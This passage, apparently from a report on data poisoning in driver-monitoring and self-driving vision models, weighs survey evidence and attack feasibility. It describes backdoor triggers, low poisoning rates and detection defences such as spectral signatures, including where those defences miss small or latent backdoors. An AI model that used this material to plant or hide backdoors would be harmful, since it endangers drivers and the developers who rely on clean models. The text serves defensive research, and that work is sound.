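Surveys differ widely on how common data poisoning is. In a 2025 poll of 3,001 security managers in the UK and US, 26% said data poisoning had affected their organisations (Mitchell, 2025, *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks*). The poll came from IO, a security and compliance specialist (Infosecurity Magazine, *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*), which therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, only 2 of 139 practitioners (1.4%) described a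 case of poisoning.

How the researchers asked may explain much of the gap. In the 2022 survey, 24 people said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened. Only five described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security problems, and nine gave answers too vague to classify. Two of the five attacks concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. A poll that only counts people who say they have suffered poisoning could include many incidents that were not poisoning.

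### How likely is an attack on a car?

Carmakers collect much of their own data, so an outsider has less to tamper with than many experiments assume. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 47.1% of the practitioners whose training data was closed to third parties used no public data. In 20 of the 32 academic papers on backdoors that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, a range that matched few real systems. Among the practitioners in the earlier survey who dismissed poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders couldn't reach their data. Some doubted that anyone would want to attack them.

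However, an attacker may need far less data than that. Coster's head pose backdoors worked at a poisoning rate of 2%, and the cone attack on lane detectors worked at 0.55%. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can be enough for language models. Even a carmaker that records all its own pictures may use an outside labelling firm or a downloaded base model.

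The attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera at the right moment. Cao, Zou and colleagues point out in *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) that an attack on a self-driving car has to work on real objects despite changes in distance, angle, light and weather, and often against several kinds of sensor at once. These difficulties are serious for attacks that rely on a roadside object but much smaller for driver monitoring, where the face stays at roughly the same distance from the camera and a pair of glasses can remain in view for the whole journey.

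The lack of known incidents is reassuring about crude attacks, because those would make a model visibly worse. It is less reassuring about dormant backdoors, because a warning missed due to a backdoor looks like any other error. Reese and colleagues add that models can develop similar weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. Even if investigators found that a certain pair of glasses misled a gaze estimator, they might not be able to tell whether anyone had intended it. For the same reason, nobody can treat an unexplained failure as evidence of an attack.

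Suppliers of driver-monitoring systems are attractive targets. Specialist firms such as Smart Eye and Seeing Machines each sell to several carmakers, so one poisoned model could end up in cars of many brands. For the same reason, one thorough inspection at a supplier would protect all of its customers.

Attackers may still need fewer resources than defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) suggests that poisoning general-purpose AI models could take far fewer resources than building and maintaining robust defences.

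### Inspecting the training data

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. If every suspicious label comes from one annotator or one recording session, the developer can use the record to find the pattern, remove everything from that source and retrain the model. However, an insider can make false entries in the record. Hashes can show that a file has changed since someone entered it in the record, but not whether it was already poisoned at that point.

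Developers can also search the data statistically, using the features that a trained network computes for each picture. Activation clustering, described earlier, divides the pictures with the same label into groups. A related method, spectral signatures, looks for the direction in feature space along which these pictures differ most. If hᵢ is the list of features for picture i, h̄ the average for that label and v the direction of greatest variation, each picture gets the score

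scoreᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

The developer removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Suppose that 1,000 pictures share a label and 50 of them have a trigger. The clean pictures' features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the features by 6 units in one direction. The total variance in that direction is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.7, so the direction stands out. The poisoned pictures have an average score of about 33, compared with about 1 for clean ones. If only 5 pictures have the trigger, the variance is just 1.2. Natural differences, such as lighting or age, could easily produce more variance than that in another direction, and the method would then examine the wrong one.

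Yao and colleagues note that this method, like activation clustering, needs the poisoned examples. Neither helps a company that has adapted a base model with a latent backdoor, because the company's own training images are clean.

For gaze estimation, a developer could group the pictures by gaze direction instead of class, and an attack with a fixed target direction would put all its poisoned examples into one or two groups. An attack that shifts every poisoned label by the same angle, as 6DAttack does with object poses, would spread them over all the groups, with perhaps only a handful in each. Recomputing the gaze labels from the original measurements would work better against such an attack, because every poisoned label would differ from its recomputed value by the same angle.
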